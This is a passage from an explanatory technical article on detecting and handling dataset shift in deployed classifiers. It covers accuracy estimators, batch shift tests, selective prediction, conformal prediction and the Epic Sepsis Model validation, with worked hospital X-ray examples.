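| FMoW, later years and other regions | 0.998 | 0.995 |
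| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

A developer who saw the two poor fits in the last column would have had reason not to trust the estimate. But the general limit still applies to this check. If a new guideline changes the correct labels but not the images, every pair of networks agrees exactly as often as before, so the check cannot detect the change.

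Researchers also have not fully explained why the two lines match. Baek and colleagues found the match only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests or nearest neighbours. It held both for networks with different architectures and for copies of one network saved at different points in training, so a developer may not have to train many networks from scratch.

### Where the estimators fail

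Yu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well ten such estimators rank a set of trained models on each of the 29 shifted datasets in ODP-Bench. A value of 1 means the ranking is exactly right, and −1 means it is exactly reversed. They call an estimator effective if the correlation exceeds 0.7.

| Shifted dataset | ATC | Agreement | Effective estimators, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
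| CIFAR-10-C, corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert, women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

A high correlation does not guarantee a good estimate of accuracy, because an estimator that was always 20 points too high would still rank the models perfectly. A negative correlation, as on Camelyon17, is dangerous because a hospital that chose the network with the highest agreement-based score would tend to choose a bad one.

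In the last three datasets, the test data come from a group for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, so the networks learn to confidently classify men as not blond. To check that the shortcut was the cause, Yu and colleagues tested five estimators on one class at a time in another dataset that has no strong shortcut. The correlations were mostly high, averaging 0.64 to 0.79 across the seven classes.

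One approach is to use a second model that doesn't share the classifier's shortcuts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the classifier's predictions with CLIP's and measures how well the classifier agrees with the result to estimate its performance. The average error over 18 datasets was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method. With SigLIP, a similar model, in place of CLIP, the error was 7.3. The improvement over the earlier method is therefore smaller than the difference between the two outside models, and neither is likely to help much with images unlike those it was trained on.

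### Tests on batches of inputs

A monitor can test whether a batch of new inputs comes from the same distribution as the old ones, which is simpler than estimating accuracy. It computes a statistic on both sets and checks whether the two values differ by more than chance would explain. Garg and colleagues cite work by Rabanser and colleagues as evidence that such tests can detect shifts in practice.

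Suppose a network has predicted pneumonia for 30% of 10,000 old X-rays and predicts it for 36% of a new batch. If the new batch has 50 X-rays, the difference is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. If it has 400, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one this large only about 1% of the time.

A batch can reveal a shift that single inputs don't. In the noisy-scanner example, no single value of $g$ is clearly abnormal, but its variance across all X-rays rises from 2 to 3, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors with 200 new X-rays. The batch test gives a warning, while average confidence and ATC both indicate an improvement.

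The test does not show whether the change is harmful. A better scanner that halved the noise would increase accuracy from 84% to 92%, but it would also change the variance and trigger an alarm. Similarly, the networks of Ulmer and colleagues still predicted deaths well on patients from a clearly different source. With enough data, a test will also detect trivial changes. If each set had 100,000 X-rays, a rise in pneumonia predictions from 30% to 30.5% would be statistically significant.

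Testing many features produces more false alarms. Ulmer and colleagues computed 588 features for each patient and tested them one by one to check that the groups they left out of training differed from the remaining patients. At the 5% level, about 29 of the 588 tests would be significant even if nothing had changed, so a monitor that tests every feature needs a stricter level for each test. An alarm from a batch test is best treated as a reason to collect labels.

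### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and the remaining cases go to a person. The two measures of performance are coverage, which is the share of cases the classifier answers, and the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold normally lowers both.

The next table applies three thresholds to the network in the scanner example. It was perfectly calibrated on the old scanner.

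| Minimum confidence | Coverage, old scanner | Error, old scanner | Coverage, new scanner | Error, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (always answer) | 100% | 16% | 100% | 24% |
| 70% | 80% | 10% | 82% | 19% |
| 90% | 48% | 4% | 54% | 13% |

On the new scanner, a threshold of 90% still lowers the error rate from 24% to 13%, but 13% is more than three times the rate the hospital measured before the shift. Coverage also rises, so a manager who watched only the number of cases passed to doctors would think the system had improved.

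The two parts of the method fail separately. Selection only requires confidence to rank cases correctly, while choosing a threshold for a target error rate also requires a known relationship between confidence and accuracy. In the example, the ranking is still perfect and only the threshold is wrong.

Language models can use the same approach. Zollo and colleagues varied the share of questions left unanswered from 5% to 90% for nine reasoning models. Their confidence score, learned from agreement between pairs of answers, raised accuracy on the remaining questions more than token probabilities or the confidence percentages the models stated. With stated percentages, accuracy stopped improving once the models skipped about half of the questions. The score also estimated accuracy realistically for both the answered and the skipped questions. However, these tests used the same datasets as the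 training questions. When the researchers changed the language or subject, they measured calibration but not selective prediction.

Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, did test selective prediction on shifted images, including ImageNetV2 and new cameras from iWildCam. They paired a large fine-tuned network with a much smaller one and added their logits, using one weight for each:

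$$z = a\,z_{\text{large}} + b\,z_{\text{small}}.$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ are chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out familiar data, so $b$ can fall to zero if the small network doesn't help. With 10–20% more computation than the large network alone, the pair improved accuracy and selective prediction on both familiar and shifted images. An ensemble of large networks takes more computation and may be less varied, because copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tend to end up with similar parameters. But $a$ and $b$ are still fitted to familiar data, so the threshold still needs to be checked at a new site.

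A system that abstains more often under shift is safer than one that makes more mistakes, and there is some evidence that a system can do this. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) tests a method that accepts a network's label only when it can keep the share of false labels below a limit. As the brightness of ImageNet photographs was altered more strongly, the method accepted fewer labels, but the share of false labels among them hardly changed. However, brightness is one of the milder corruptions for a ResNet, and the method has no guarantee under shift.

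### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of classes instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The standard version starts with $n$ labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on. Each gets a score of $1-\pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. For a guarantee of $1-\alpha$, the threshold $t$ is the score in position

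$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when we sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a new input, the set contains every class $k$ with $1-\pi_k \le t$.

With 99 examples and a target of 90%, $t$ is the 90th lowest score. If $t$ is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. When the classifier gives pneumonia 0.84, oedema 0.11 and healthy 0.04, the set contains only pneumonia. When the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the set contains pneumonia and oedema, and the hospital can pass the case to a doctor.

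The proof relies on the fact that if the new example comes from the same distribution as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier produces large sets. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so the sets could contain the correct label for 95% of healthy patients but only 60% of those with pneumonia, if pneumonia is rare enough.

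Shift breaks the symmetry, so in the scanner example, sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time on the old scanner contain it only 82% of the time on the new one. A doctor could not tell this from the sets. A set that contains both diagnoses would alert the doctor, but the share of such sets falls slightly, from 14% to 12%.

Under covariate shift, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Each old score counts in proportion to $q(x)/p(x)$, so examples that resemble the new inputs have more influence on the threshold. This requires an unchanged rule linking inputs to labels, old examples of every kind of new input, and a good estimate of the ratio. It also uses up data. Suppose 20% of 1,000 old X-rays are blurred but 80% of new ones are. The blurred X-rays get a weight of 4 and the sharp ones 0.25, and the usual formula for effective sample size gives

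$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.25^2 + 200 \times 4^2} \approx 308.$$

The 1,000 weighted examples are then about as informative as 308 ordinary ones.

Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class does not change, so a separate threshold for each class is enough. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that such thresholds keep coverage close to its target. It also proves that if the shift is unrestricted, more unlabelled inputs cannot determine the right thresholds. A method that must cover every class under every possible shift needs larger prediction sets.

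*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) instead bounds how much a shift could weaken the guarantee. Its general bounds cover two extreme cases, one where the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the new data and one where the correct labels are random. The method needs no new labels, but the bounds may be loose when nothing is known about the shift.

A few labels can help more. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model to predict when an existing classifier is right on the new data. This can be easier than retraining the classifier. If clerks at a new hospital enter the wrong diagnosis at random in 10% of cases, a good classifier's apparent error rate will rise by about 10 percentage points on every kind of input, and the second model only has to learn the size of that increase.

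### A sepsis model in use

A deployed system can run for a long time before anyone establishes how well it works, as the Epic Sepsis Model did. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that several outside evaluations then found the model poorly calibrated and poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without it. The AUC in such evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

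Dataset shift was probably only one cause. Version 1 used the same coefficients at every hospital, but Wong and colleagues also mention that it used antibiotics as a predictor, so it may have partly detected that doctors already suspected an infection. Researchers could not have found either problem from the scores alone and had to compare them with what happened to the patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and lets each hospital adjust it to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same patients, covering 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table gives the results for version 2. The threshold is the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

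| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But even after local adjustment, the same score meant different things in different hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own threshold of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 health organisations still used version 1.

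Checking outcomes is hard because the model can influence them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient showed organ damage. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues thought a large effect was unlikely because sepsis rates stayed the same after the hospitals switched to the new model, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

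### The cost of passing cases to people

The alerts also create work for staff, who at the four sites would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Staff who see so many false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously, which would make the true ones less useful.

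If a review costs $c_r$, a mistake costs $c_m$, and the reviewer is always right, the system should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds $c_r/c_m$. For example, if a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, the system should abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%. The table applies this rule to 1,000 X-rays in the scanner example, with the cost of each review set to 1.

| Scanner and threshold | X-rays passed to a doctor | Mistakes in automatic answers | Total cost |
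|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner, 90% | 521 | 18 | 700 |
| New scanner, 90% | 459 | 69 | 1,150 |
| New scanner, 98.8% | 789 | 12 | 910 |

When the classifier reports 98.8% confidence on an X-ray from the new scanner, it is right 90% of the time. Correcting the threshold lowers the total cost, but doctors must read 789 X-rays instead of 459. If they have time for only 500, the hospital must accept more mistakes, hire more doctors or stop using the classifier on that scanner.

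To find the right threshold, the hospital needs correct diagnoses for some of the X-rays that the classifier answered. Checking only those it abstained on would never reveal confident mistakes. A doctor who checked 100 randomly chosen automatic answers would expect to find about 4 mistakes with the old scanner and 13 with the new one, so a sample this small would usually reveal the problem. If the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day and a doctor checks 20 automatic answers daily, checking 100 takes five days. By then the classifier will have made about 345 mistakes, compared with 90 on the old scanner.
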